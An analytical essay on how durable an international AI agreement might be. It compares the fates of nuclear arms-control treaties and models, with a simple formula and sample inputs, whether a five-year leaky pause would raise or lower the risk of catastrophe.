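Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two. It bases this on START and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

| Agreement | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| START | 1994 to 2009 | Expired on schedule, and New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty later expired |
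| Iran deal | 2016 to 2018 | The United States withdrew |

The Iran deal is the most discouraging case for an AI agreement. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but a new American president thought it was a bad deal and withdrew. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. New START weakened when inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia later suspended its participation, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. An AI agreement that lost its inspectors might remain formally in force while covert projects grew.

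These three cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The agreements lasted about 32 years in total, or one ending for every 11 years. If that rate applied to AI, an agreement would have about a 60 percent chance of ending within ten years, but a standard 95 percent interval for that chance runs from 17 to 93 percent.

The choice of cases matters just as much. All three agreements were included because they ended. Adding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which are all still in force, lowers the ten-year figure to about 15 percent. But the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning, so an agreement's survival does not prove that it works. START also had a fixed term, so its expiry on schedule is weak evidence about the chance of a sudden collapse.

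An AI agreement would require its members to give up far more than any of these, and the technology it restricts would change faster. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance within five years would be about 28 percent. The project lists a more serious study of how often deals fail as future work.

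Several choices could make an agreement last longer or end less badly. Friedman recommends starting with narrow duties and concessions that governments can reverse, along with rules for withdrawal and domestic laws that survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he may regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should probably come first and would make a deal more likely. The regulation could also remain in place if the deal failed.

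The members would also need a way to settle disagreements. One critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario says it explains how governments would see each other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to permit. A fixed term would give governments a deadline for agreeing on what comes next, but they would also know when to have chips ready for a new race.

### Two five-year pauses

Suppose a leaky pause lasts five years and then collapses into a race. Let R be the chance that a race without any agreement ends in catastrophe. Let c be the chance of a catastrophe during the pause, from a covert project or a permitted one. Safety research during the pause removes a share s of the original race's risk. The restart then has a chance h of turning an otherwise safe outcome into a catastrophe, because developers have more chips or the cautious ones have lost their lead. The total risk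 with the pause is

c + (1 − c) × [R(1 − s) + (1 − R(1 − s)) × h]

| Input | Pause reduces risk | Pause raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a race without an agreement, R | 50% | 10% |
| Risk during the pause, c | 4% | 4% |
| Share of race risk that research removes, s | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the restart ruins a safe outcome, h | 10% | 10% |
| **Total risk with the pause** | **44%** | **20%** |

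The 50 percent matches Christiano's coin flip, and the 10 percent is Forethought's example in the dry tinder criticism. The other inputs are invented. The same pause reduces the risk by six percentage points in one case and nearly doubles it in the other, because when the original race is more dangerous, research can reduce the risk by more and a bad restart can't increase it by as much. With these inputs, the pause helps only if the original race has more than about a 34 percent chance of catastrophe.

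Changing just one of the other inputs can also reverse the first result. The pause stops helping if the risk during it exceeds about 15 percent, if research removes less than about 16 percent of the race's risk, or if the restart ruins more than about 20 percent of otherwise safe outcomes.

In the second case, the total risk would be slightly above 10 percent even if the restart did no damage, because the danger during the pause would outweigh the benefit of research. That may be too pessimistic, since a covert project is also less likely to lose control of its AI in a world where AI is easier to align. If c and h were each 1 percent, the pause would reduce the total risk to about 9 percent.

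Davidson's version of the low-risk case assumes that a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion and that Plan A's extra chips make one possible. If Whitfill and Wu are right that the number of chips does not determine whether an explosion is possible, h should be lower in this case, though a sudden burst of progress could still be dangerous.

Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander thinks this would justify limiting any delay to decades, so it should matter little over five years. If AI would have reduced the risk from those dangers by 0.1 percentage points a year, a five-year pause would add half a percentage point of risk.

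People who disagree about R will probably also disagree about s. With a 99 percent risk in the original race and the other inputs unchanged, the pause would reduce the total risk to 73 percent. But anyone that pessimistic probably expects five years of research to achieve little. If the research removed only 5 percent of the race's risk, the total would still be 95 percent. A short pause is most valuable if alignment is hard enough to make a race dangerous but easy enough for researchers to make real progress before the agreement ends.
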